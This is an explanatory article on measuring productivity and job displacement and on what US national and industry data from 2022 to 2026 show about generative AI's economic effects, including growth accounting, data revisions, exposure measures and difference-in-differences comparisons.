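# AI in the productivity and employment data, and what comparative advantage implies for jobs

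## How are productivity and job displacement measured?

Productivity is the ratio of what an economy produces to the labour and other resources used to produce it. Over the long run, productivity growth limits how fast average living standards can rise. Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, spread quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have since disagreed about whether it is raising national productivity and how it is affecting employment. They work mostly with data that statistical agencies designed for other purposes. Because national accounts don't separate out the output that AI made possible, and payroll records don't show whether a post stayed empty because of AI, researchers have to infer AI's effects from changes in broader figures.

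### Labour productivity, capital deepening and TFP

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A repair shop that fixes 1,000 phones in 500 hours has a labour productivity of two phones an hour. For a country, statisticians add up the value of output, strip out inflation and divide by total hours. (Some sources divide by the number of workers instead, in which case a shorter working week looks like a fall in productivity.)

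The shop can raise that ratio by buying better test equipment. Economists call this capital deepening, which is a rise in capital (equipment, buildings, software and other lasting assets) per hour worked. The shop can also reorganise its work to fix more phones with the same people and equipment. This raises total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

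Growth accounting separates the two. It starts from a production function, $Y = A\,f(K, H)$, in which output $Y$ depends on capital $K$, hours $H$ and the level of TFP, $A$. Assume that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that each input earns what it adds to production. A 1% rise in capital then raises output by $s_K$ percent, where $s_K$ is capital's share of income, and a 1% rise in hours raises it by $1 - s_K$ percent. Writing $g$ for a growth rate:

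$$g_Y = g_A + s_K\,g_K + (1 - s_K)\,g_H$$

Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the identity that economists use:

$$g_{Y/H} = g_A + s_K\,g_{K/H}$$

Growth in output per hour equals growth in total factor productivity (TFP) plus capital's income share times growth in capital per hour. Suppose capital's share is 0.35, and capital per hour and output per hour both rise 2% in a year. Capital deepening accounts for 0.35 × 2% = 0.7 percentage points of the growth in output per hour, and TFP growth accounts for the remaining 1.3 points.

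The economist Robert Solow derived this relation in the 1950s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still builds on it in its handbook of methods, *Productivity Measures*. Nobody observes TFP directly. It is a residual, the growth left after the subtraction, so it includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as new technology. It also includes errors in measuring output or inputs.

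The Bureau of Labor Statistics also adds a term for labour composition, because an hour's work from an experienced graduate usually adds more than an hour from a school-leaver. Its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) release split 2025 labour productivity growth of 2.2% into 0.8 percentage points from TFP, 0.9 from capital deepening and 0.4 from labour composition, which sum to 2.1 because of rounding. The Bureau publishes these estimates once a year, and those for the latest year are always preliminary.

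AI can contribute to either capital deepening or TFP. Servers in a data centre are capital, so part of what they yield counts as capital deepening, while a firm that produces more with its existing staff and machines raises TFP. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that the accounts may attribute AI's gains to the wrong component. A modest TFP figure is therefore weak evidence that AI has had little effect.

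### How the quarterly US figure comes together

The US productivity figure reported in the news is labour productivity in the nonfarm business sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it each quarter by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked.

The headline productivity figure measures output as gross domestic product minus the output of farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the housing services that homeowners in effect provide to themselves. The remainder was about 76% of GDP in 2025. Statisticians leave out government and nonprofits mainly because they estimate those sectors' output largely from wage bills, so output moves almost automatically with labour input and measured productivity barely changes. The headline figure therefore won't reflect the gain if AI makes a public school or a nonprofit hospital more efficient.

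Calculating hours worked takes more steps. A monthly survey of employers provides counts of jobs and paid hours. The bureau then uses a compensation survey to subtract paid leave and a household survey to add off-the-clock work. The household survey also covers the self-employed and people who work unpaid in a family business.

Agencies and newspapers quote the result in two forms that are easy to confuse. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release of 5 November, productivity grew 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and also 2.1%. The higher number is an annualised quarterly rate. Output per hour rose about 0.9% from the second quarter to the third, and four quarters in a row at that pace would compound to 3.6%. The lower number is the year-on-year rate, which compares the quarter with the same quarter of 2025. With $V_t$ for the productivity index in quarter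 $t$:

$$\text{annualised} = 100\left[\left(\frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}\right)^4 - 1\right] \qquad \text{year-on-year} = 100\left[\frac{V_t}{V_{t-4}} - 1\right]$$

Annualising raises the quarterly growth factor to the fourth power, which magnifies noise. If the bureau overestimates one quarter's index by 0.25%, the annualised rate is about one percentage point too high, while the year-on-year rate is only about 0.25 points too high. The year-on-year rate is therefore more reliable for tracking a slow-moving influence such as a new technology, and averages over several years are more reliable still.

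Revisions are a further reason for patience. Reuters reported on 24 March 2026 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8%. The estimate had fallen to 1.6% by early June and is 1.2% in the November release, less than half the original figure. Some revisions are upward, as when the estimate for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%.

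Some of these changes come from better data on output, which the Commerce Department revises every September, this time back to 2021. Others come from new estimates of hours worked. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours for six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged. Together with a new quarter of data, that raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Growth averaged 1.5% in the previous business cycle, so this increase makes up 0.2 of the about 0.7 points of faster growth that economists want to explain. The bureau will publish its next revision on 8 December 2026.

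### AI exposure and AI adoption

Researchers use AI exposure to identify which workers AI might affect. It is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone in the occupation uses it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use a test introduced by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023 of whether access to an AI system could cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. They asked AI models to apply the test to 18,796 pairings of occupation and task from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what workers do.

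A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system passes the test unaided, 0.5 if the system would need extra software, deeper integration or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by working time. If clerks spend half their time on tasks that score 1, a fifth on tasks that score 0.5 and the rest on tasks that score 0, their occupation has an exposure of 0.6, but this does not mean AI will take over 60% of their work.

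The 0.5 weight is a convention for how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet, and no data can show what the right amount is. With that weight, Mouchel and colleagues count fewer workers as exposed than under the 2023 scores, but they count more than under those scores when they include only tasks that AI can speed up without additional software. Two studies can therefore produce different counts of exposed workers even if they make the same assessment of what AI can do.

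AI adoption means actual use of AI, and measures of it are also incomplete. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people use its model Claude for, and in the comparison by Mouchel and colleagues, only 7.6% of tasks showed any use. These data leave out, for example, a lawyer's use of a specialist legal product. The US Census Bureau instead asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. This question doesn't distinguish a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot from one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

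### Why a fall in exposed jobs is not yet an effect of AI

Most studies of AI and labour demand rank occupations by their exposure to AI and then compare their employment trends, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes. But exposed occupations have other things in common. Much of the work is desk work that can be done from home and requires a degree. Technology companies employ many of these workers, and US interest rates began to rise in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Any of these factors could explain a fall in employment in exposed occupations after 2022.

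Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examine rival explanations for one such pattern. Using payroll records for millions of US workers, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers in less exposed ones. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. They present their findings as descriptive, not causal.

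AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that formal education teaches. If so, adjusting for education might remove a rival explanation or the effect of AI itself, and researchers cannot tell which from payroll data alone. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not has a different problem, because firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do may already have been growing faster.

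The same caution applies to reassuring results, because employment in an exposed occupation can stay steady even when AI has held back growth that would otherwise have happened.

### Losing a task, a job or all work

Displacement occurs when workers lose tasks or jobs because a machine now does the work. A worker can lose a task without losing the job. For example, a translator whose software writes the first draft may keep the job and spend more time checking drafts and working with clients.

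Jobs are displaced when the agency needs fewer translators, which can happen without dismissals if it stops replacing people who leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring and less from increased departures, so a count of layoffs would have missed most of it.

Someone who loses a translation job, or never gets one, may find other work. Total employment is then unchanged, though the new job may pay less. If they find nothing, total employment is lower, but the unemployment rate may not rise, because it includes only people who are looking for work. Soto and colleagues therefore track the share of young people in the labour force alongside unemployment, layoffs and job openings.

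### Why pay tends towards the marginal product

The pay of those who stay in work depends on the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more hour of work. Suppose an extra hour in the phone repair shop brings in $40 after the cost of parts, and an hour's labour costs $30. The owner gains by adding hours, and so do competing shops. As they compete for repairers, the wage rises, while each added hour brings in less because the benches fill and the profitable repairs run out. Shops stop adding hours when the last one brings in roughly what it costs. If the wage were higher than what the last hour brings in, owners would cut hours until the two were roughly equal.

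The wage only tends towards this level. An employer with few local rivals can pay less, and long contracts slow the adjustment. Growth accounting depends on the same reasoning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cannot observe marginal products, so it assumes competitive markets and uses each input's share of costs instead. Where competition is weak, the estimated split between capital deepening and TFP is inaccurate.

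Labour productivity is the average output per hour worked, and it can rise while the marginal product, the output added by an extra hour of work, falls. Hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. With output of $100 an hour and a labour share of 60%, pay is $60. If automation raises output to $110 an hour but cuts the labour share to 54%, pay falls to $59.40. Productivity has risen by 10%, but an extra hour of human work is worth slightly less.

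### Productivity gains with and without job losses

Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether generative AI has raised output per hour enough to show up in national data. The second is whether workers will still find well-paid jobs as AI takes over more tasks. Some economists expect that they will because of comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least other work.

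A productivity gain does not by itself determine what happens to jobs, because output can change too. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson explains that higher productivity lowers costs and therefore prices, and customers respond by buying more. For example, a firm whose 100 employees each produce 10% more per hour needs 91 employees if sales stay the same, 100 if lower prices raise sales by 10%, and 109 if sales rise by 20%.

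## What do the official US productivity figures show?

US output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much of the difference comes from AI. In the latest estimate, for July to September 2026, it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in nonfarm businesses and 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts year-on-year growth for nonfarm businesses at 2.1%.

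The productivity release of 8 December will probably raise both nonfarm figures. It will be the first to reflect the Commerce Department's late-November revision of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, their output grew about 1.2 percentage points faster than first estimated (0.9 ÷ 0.76). If the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, annualised productivity growth would then be about 4.8% and the year-on-year rate about 2.4%.

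### Growth since the pandemic

According to Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. It grew by nearly 3.0% a year in the boom of 1995–2004, as computers and the internet spread through American business.

Syverson calculates that an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year would make GDP per person 7% higher after a decade. Over the four years or so since mid-2022, this extra growth has added up to about 3%. So AI can account for at most a few percent of today's output per hour, unless productivity would have grown more slowly without AI than it did in the 2010s.

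Syverson starts the count in mid-2022 because the pandemic distorted the earlier figures. Productivity jumped in 2020 and later fell back, and he attributes most of the swing to measurement. Younger and less-educated workers lost their jobs first, which raised the average output of those still working even if nobody produced more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics index of labour composition, which tracks the age, education and sex of the workforce, normally grows about 0.5% a year. It grew 2.8% in 2020 and fell 0.8% in 2021.

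Counting from just after such a swing could exaggerate the pickup if productivity was unusually low at the time. This problem seems small, because average growth over a longer period that includes the whole swing is almost the same as Syverson's figure. In its August release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth at 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026.

Output grew 2.5% a year over that longer span, while hours worked grew only 0.4%. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hours rose just 0.2%. The economy has been expanding with very little extra labour, as it would under widespread automation. Retirements and lower immigration would also hold down hours, so this pattern does not point to AI in particular.

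### Why Brynjolfsson and Furman see AI in the data

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect on US productivity had become visible. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas, summarises his argument. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just lowered its payroll count by about 403,000 jobs, while GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025 still looked strong at 3.7%. If fewer people produced the same output, productivity must have been higher than the earlier figures implied. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He took this as the upswing of a "J-curve", a pattern in which a new technology holds down measured productivity before raising it.

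Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, had doubted that AI was affecting the national figures. He changed his mind on 5 March 2026, the day the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its lower estimates of hours worked. He calculated that productivity had grown 2.8% over one year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six. Output per hour was also 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, before the pandemic.

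Furman also compared business cycles from peak to peak, which removes much of the effect of booms and recessions. On that measure, the current cycle had the second-fastest productivity growth since 1973, behind only the dotcom era, but it was about average for the period since the Second World War. Growth in the 2010s was unusually slow, so part of the pickup could be a return to normal growth unrelated to AI.

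Furman concluded only that AI may be contributing, and he relied on studies of individual businesses as well as the national data. Imas also changed his assessment in March, after the same revision.

Brynjolfsson and Furman used data available by early March, and most of the official estimates have weakened since. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August release, productivity grew 2.1% from 2024 to 2025, or 2.5% between the final quarters of the two years. Nonfarm business output grew at an annualised 1.3% in the last quarter of 2025, well below Brynjolfsson's figure of 3.7% for GDP. The one-year growth rate that Furman put at 2.8% has fallen to 2.1%, or perhaps 2.4% once the Bureau includes the new GDP estimate. Productivity is still growing faster than in the 2010s, but the evidence that growth accelerated further in 2025 has mostly disappeared.

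A bigger problem for the argument is that the revisions change the measured size of the pickup but don't show what caused it. A lower job count raises measured productivity by the same amount whether firms managed with fewer people because of AI, better logistics or harder work by their staff. The 403,000 jobs are also only about 0.25% of US payrolls. Removing them raises output per worker by about that much once and doesn't raise growth in later years.

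Brynjolfsson acknowledges that most businesses use AI only for narrow tasks such as translation and summaries. He expects more from a small group of intensive users who hand whole projects to AI agents and finish weeks of work in hours. If one worker in 50 used AI this way, each would have to produce 50% more to raise national output per hour by 1%. Productivity statistics cannot show whether heavy users are achieving gains that large, because they do not separate those users from other workers.

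### The pickup began before AI was in wide use

Syverson's period of faster growth began several months before ChatGPT's release, and Furman's began almost three years before it. AI investment was still small relative to the economy in 2022. Syverson therefore doubts that AI alone started the acceleration.

He points to another possible explanation whose timing fits better. As the economy emerged from the pandemic, Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates. Both can raise productivity without new technology. A worker who leaves a badly run warehouse for a well-run one produces more per hour, which raises output per hour across the economy even though neither warehouse has changed.

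Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff working paper largely completed in June. They judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far and think the recent pickup "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI. They find that adoption is rising fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

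Carollo and colleagues think AI is probably a general purpose technology, one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. They expect it to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think growth may increase over the next several years as firms learn to use it well.

The timing objection is strong against the claim that AI caused the pickup, but much weaker against the claim that AI is contributing now, because one cause can take over from another. Syverson allows for this, and thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts.

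Productivity growth did not rise again as AI adoption spread in 2024, 2025 and 2026, though it should have if AI's contribution had grown while everything else stayed the same. Productivity grew 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August data, and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. AI could account for a large part of current growth only if the forces behind the original pickup faded as AI's contribution grew. That could well have happened, since the burst of job changes after the pandemic was likely to be temporary, but this can't be checked from the national totals.

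Direct estimates of AI's contribution differ widely. Imas lists two from 2025. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would add about 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth that year. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculated that generative AI might have raised labour productivity by as much as 1.1% to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. Spread over about three years, that is about 0.4 points a year, which would be more than half of the pickup.

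The St. Louis calculation uses workers' own reports of the time they save and assumes that they turn the saved time into output, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a central estimate. Both figures predate the increase in adoption during 2026.

A contribution of 0.4 points a year would be hard to see in the quarterly data even if it were real. By August 2026, revisions had lowered the official estimate of productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.6%. Those are annual rates, so the revision lowered the level of productivity by about 0.3%, or roughly three-quarters of what AI adds in a year on the St. Louis estimate.

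### Has total factor productivity picked up too?

Published accounts of TFP seem to conflict. Syverson writes in a footnote that TFP, like labour productivity, has grown faster than in the 2010s. In May, *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Abdelrahman and Foerster, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found no strong evidence of a lasting shift to higher growth. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026), a *Fortune* article on their findings, reports that labour productivity has made solid gains but TFP has grown little since a surge after the pandemic.

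Much of the conflict comes from the choice of period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the following average annual growth rates for private nonfarm businesses, in percent:

| Period | Labour productivity | TFP | Capital per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
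| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Syverson is right about the long averages. TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year in 2007–19 to 1.0% in 2019–25, which accounts for more than half of the 0.7-point pickup in labour productivity. TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, so the San Francisco economists are right that the recent trend is weaker, but the preliminary 0.8% for 2025 is still above the 2007–19 average.

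The slowdown is awkward for anyone who attributes the TFP pickup to AI, because growth fell by almost half in 2025 as adoption rose.

Some economists prefer a different series, also from the San Francisco Fed, that adjusts TFP for utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use the workers and equipment they already have. Consider the phone repair shop in a slow month. The repairers wait for customers and the test equipment stands idle. When customers return, the same staff and equipment fix more phones per hour, so measured TFP rises although the shop has learned nothing new. The adjustment subtracts the growth of utilisation, $g_U$, from the growth of TFP:

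$$g_A^{\text{adjusted}} = g_A - g_U$$

If TFP grew 0.8% in a year and utilisation rose 0.5%, technology or organisation would have improved by only 0.3%. If utilisation instead fell 0.5%, the improvement would be 1.3%.

In May, the investment firm GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) cited the adjusted San Francisco series as a sign that productivity growth had been slowing. This matches the direction of the latest official figures. The two series are not interchangeable, though, because the official one is annual and not adjusted for utilisation, while the San Francisco one is quarterly and covers the whole business sector.

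The adjusted series is in principle better for judging a new technology, because it tries to remove the effects of busy and slack periods. But it also requires an estimate of how hard people and machines are working across the economy. Nobody observes this, so the bank's economists infer it largely from changes in average working hours. If an office automated half its paperwork and kept the same working day, that estimate would not change. Because the adjusted series relies so heavily on estimates, a few weak quarters are not enough to show that AI has had no effect.

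Abdelrahman and Foerster see a precedent for today's mixed signals in the 1990s, which gives them reason for "cautious optimism". Bove explains that labour productivity accelerated more than TFP from about mid-1996, and that the full gains from the internet appeared in the data only several years later. The parallel is a weak basis for a forecast. An investment boom that ended in disappointment would also make labour productivity grow faster than TFP, at least for a while, because new equipment increases capital per hour whether or not it proves as useful as expected.

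### Building AI is different from using it

Investment in AI can raise GDP before AI helps anyone work faster. A July staff note from the Federal Reserve (2026) distinguishes growth that comes from AI investment from changes in how the wider economy works. According to the note, financial markets had responded strongly to news about AI, but output and employment data showed limited signs of a broad transformation. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines how the national accounts record AI investment and production.

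The accounts add up spending on final goods and services and then subtract imports:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

Here $C$ is household consumption, $I$ is investment, $G$ is government spending, $X$ is exports and $M$ is imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in Virginia, including $6 billion on chips and other imported equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. The formula subtracts the $6 billion because investment includes it and GDP should count only domestic production.

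The remaining $4 billion pays for construction, electrical work, American-made equipment and engineering. Statisticians record this output as the work proceeds, months or years before the data centre serves a customer. The direct contribution of AI spending to US growth is therefore smaller than the headline figures suggest, especially because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips.

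Price increases widen the gap further. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Productivity statistics use output adjusted for inflation, so a company that pays 20% more for the same servers has not increased its real investment.

A rise in GDP raises productivity only if the new production yields more per hour than the economy's average. If the average is $100 an hour and the domestic work on the data centre takes 40 million hours, that work also yields $100 an hour ($4 billion ÷ 40 million) and the average stays the same. If the work takes only 20 million hours, it yields $200 an hour and raises the national average, even if office workers get no faster.

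GSFM argues that the US is in this second situation, with AI investment raising output while needing little labour, and that only a small part of the population may have become more productive by using AI. The argument is plausible for high-value engineering and equipment, but less so for ordinary building work. It also depends on how much of the spending stays in the country. If the US imported nearly all the equipment, even a very large building programme would add little to national output per hour.

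Once data centres are running, sales of the AI services they produce add less to GDP than the revenue figures suggest. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output, which is roughly its total sales. GDP counts value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. If a law firm pays an AI company $1 million and its own fees do not change, the AI company's value added rises by $1 million and the law firm's falls by the same amount, so GDP is unchanged. If the software lets the law firm provide an extra $1.5 million of services, GDP rises by $1.5 million. Sales to households and foreign customers add to GDP directly, but sales to American businesses raise it only to the extent that those businesses produce more.

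Equipment in use should also raise capital per hour, but the official data show little sign of that yet. Capital input in private nonfarm businesses grew 2.7% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the same rate as in the two previous years. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 2025, down from 1.1 in 2024. In 2024, the latest year with detailed figures, computers and other information processing equipment added 0.3 percentage points to capital input growth, and that contribution had shrunk for two years in a row.

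That is surprising given the spending, which Syverson calls "unmissable" in the aggregate investment statistics by 2025. The preliminary method for the latest year may explain part of it. The Bureau normally tracks 90 types of capital but uses only six for its first estimate, with all business equipment in a single category. Servers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so they must earn back their cost within a few years. The detailed method therefore gives a dollar of servers more weight than a dollar of longer-lived machinery. The preliminary method, which groups them together, misses a shift from machinery to servers. If the full calculation raises capital growth for 2025, it will lower TFP growth, which is the residual.

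Even complete data on equipment would not measure the use of AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), economists who work on the US national accounts at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the accounts have no line item for AI. They therefore estimate its effects indirectly, from differences between industries.

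## Is productivity growing faster where AI is used more?

If AI is raising American productivity, growth should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. Adoption varies enough across industries to test this. Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group lists information, finance and professional services as the heaviest users in the Census Bureau's survey of firms. Mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use AI least.

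The test has to compare changes in productivity growth, because some heavy users of AI have always grown quickly. Software and telecoms companies were raising output per worker long before ChatGPT, so fast growth there today is weak evidence that AI is helping. The test also detects only differences between heavy and light users, so it would show no effect if AI had raised productivity by 1% in every industry.

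### How much can the information sector add?

The largest numbers come from a short St. Louis Fed article, *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Output per worker in the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing, rose 13.70% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17% nationally.

But output per worker in the sector had already grown by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010, against 1.22% nationally. The gap between the two growth rates therefore widened from about 6.5 percentage points to 11.5. Only the extra 5 points might be new, though that is still a large increase.

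A sector's effect on national growth depends on its size. Information employs only 1.8% of workers, but in early 2024 each of them produced about $585,000 of inflation-adjusted output a year, roughly four times the national average of $143,000. That puts the sector at about 7.3% of real GDP. If its growth rises from 7.68% to 13.70%, national growth rises by about

$$0.073 \times (13.70 - 7.68) \approx 0.44 \text{ percentage points}$$

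This would be more than half of the 0.7-point pickup in national productivity growth since mid-2022, so a sector with few workers could noticeably raise the national figure. However, the estimate is near the top of the plausible range, because the sector's prices have fallen relative to other prices, and measuring output in constant prices therefore exaggerates its current weight in the economy. With a weight of 5%, the sector's extra growth would add 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

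The 13.70% figure also covers a single year, which began about three years after national growth picked up. National growth didn't speed up during that year, so if the information industry was contributing more to it, other industries must have been contributing less.

The figure also combines gains from using AI with gains from selling it. A company that rents computing power to AI developers belongs to this sector, and it can greatly increase its sales with few extra staff. Output per worker in the sector would then jump even if nobody in publishing or broadcasting worked any faster.

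### Which industries account for the pickup?

Syverson calculates every sector's contribution to national productivity growth, which is the sector's productivity growth rate multiplied by its share of all hours worked. He then subtracts the average contribution in 2007–19 from the average in 2019–25 and compares the difference with the sector's AI adoption in 2025.

Sectors with higher AI adoption tended to increase their contributions more, but with so few sectors, the correlation is too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakens it considerably, because retail productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be a coincidence, but Syverson admits that leaving it out means treading on "thin statistical ice". Retail productivity may well have accelerated for reasons other than AI, such as online ordering.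 But the same may be true of the sectors that fit the pattern, so it would be inconsistent to exclude only retail.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Kansas City Fed, compares the 2010s with the period from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025, leaving out most of the pandemic swing. Retail, information, professional services and real estate contributed most to productivity growth in both periods, and their contributions nearly doubled on average.

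Productivity growth has also become more concentrated. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to growth and added up the contributions, starting with the lowest. The total didn't rise above zero until they had included industries producing about 64% of the economy's output, so the industries producing the other 36% account for all the net growth. A technology spreading from its first users would produce this pattern, but so would unrelated good years in a few large industries.

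They then compared industries' growth with their AI adoption. An industry with adoption 10 percentage points higher grew about 2 points a year faster between late 2023 and mid-2025, and differences in adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in growth. But adoption accounted for only 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution, for example, rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturing used AI less.

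The first result is weaker than it looks because it does not subtract the same industries' earlier growth. The second does, but it mixes AI's effect with the size of the industry. Suppose AI adds 2 points to growth in an industry that makes up 5% of the economy, while better logistics add 1 point in an industry that makes up 15%. AI then adds 0.1 points to national growth and logistics add 0.15, even though AI had the larger effect in the industry that used it. The 3% is therefore good evidence that AI does not explain most of the national pickup, but poor evidence on whether AI helps the industries that adopt it.

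Other economists sort industries by exposure to AI instead of adoption. Davis's *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, from the Dallas Fed, found that productivity in the three most exposed sectors (information, finance and professional services) had grown 3.7% a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7% in the rest of the economy. The three sectors account for 16% of hours worked and 40% of the national productivity gain. Morgan Stanley put the share from highly exposed industries above 80% in a note of 6 November, according to 财联社's Chinese news digest *海外研选日报1109* (2026). The bank attributed the gains mainly to rising output and capital deepening, so they could reflect spending on equipment as much as any change in how people work.

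These shares also measure how fast exposed industries are growing, not whether their growth has sped up. Soto and colleagues plotted output per hour over a longer period for industries with high, medium and low exposure. The most exposed group appears to grow faster, but all three trends have been fairly steady, which suggests that much of the gap Davis found predates generative AI. A recent gain of a few tenths of a point a year could still be missed in groups this broad, and Soto and colleagues regard a widening gap between the groups as one of the signs to watch for.

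### Difference-in-differences

Highfill and Samuels made the most formal attempt to separate a new effect from an old gap. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The calculation above of how far the information sector's lead had widened is a simple version. With $\bar g$ for a group's average growth rate:

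$$\text{estimate} = (\bar g_{\text{AI, after}} - \bar g_{\text{AI, before}}) - (\bar g_{\text{other, after}} - \bar g_{\text{other, before}})$$

The first bracket removes any lasting advantage of the AI-using industries, and the second removes the effect of events common to both groups, such as a recession. The result is AI's effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption.

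Highfill and Samuels ranked 19 sectors by the share of firms using AI in 2022 and labelled the top quarter AI-intensive. These were information, real estate, professional services, company head offices and education. They applied the labels to 61 more detailed industries and took 2022 as the first year in which AI could have had an effect. The group averages, in percent a year, are enough to reproduce their main estimates:

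| | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
| Labour productivity, other | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| TFP, AI-intensive | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| TFP, other | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |

For labour productivity, the estimate is 1.3 percentage points a year. Nearly all of it comes from the other industries, where growth fell by 1.22 points, while growth in AI-intensive industries rose by only 0.08 points. The result therefore implies an AI effect only if AI-intensive industries would have had the same slump without AI. That is hard to believe of 2022 and 2023, when the recovery from the pandemic affected restaurants, airlines and warehouses very differently from software firms and head offices.

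The TFP estimate of 2.1 points is stronger, partly on statistical grounds and partly because more than half of it reflects faster growth in the AI-intensive industries themselves. But generative AI is unlikely to be the cause, because almost half of the "after" period came before ChatGPT's release. The survey used to identify AI-intensive industries also counted any firm as an AI user if it used or even tested machine learning, speech recognition or similar tools in 2020–22.

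The estimates also depend heavily on which industries count as AI-intensive. Highfill and Samuels repeated the exercise with sectors ranked by AI use in 2018, keeping the same start date. The only change in the top group was that finance replaced education. The labour productivity estimate fell from 1.3 points to 0.55 and the TFP estimate from 2.1 to 0.9, and neither new estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Finance is now among the heaviest users of AI, so the grouping with the weaker result is closer to today's pattern of adoption.

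### Europe and the United Kingdom

Comparing countries is another way to check, since the same AI products are available in most rich economies but people use them to different degrees. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries for *Mind the Gap*. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the European countries, which ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. Americans also spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, about twice the British share and more than three times the share in Germany, France or Italy, according to the economists' summary, the St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026).

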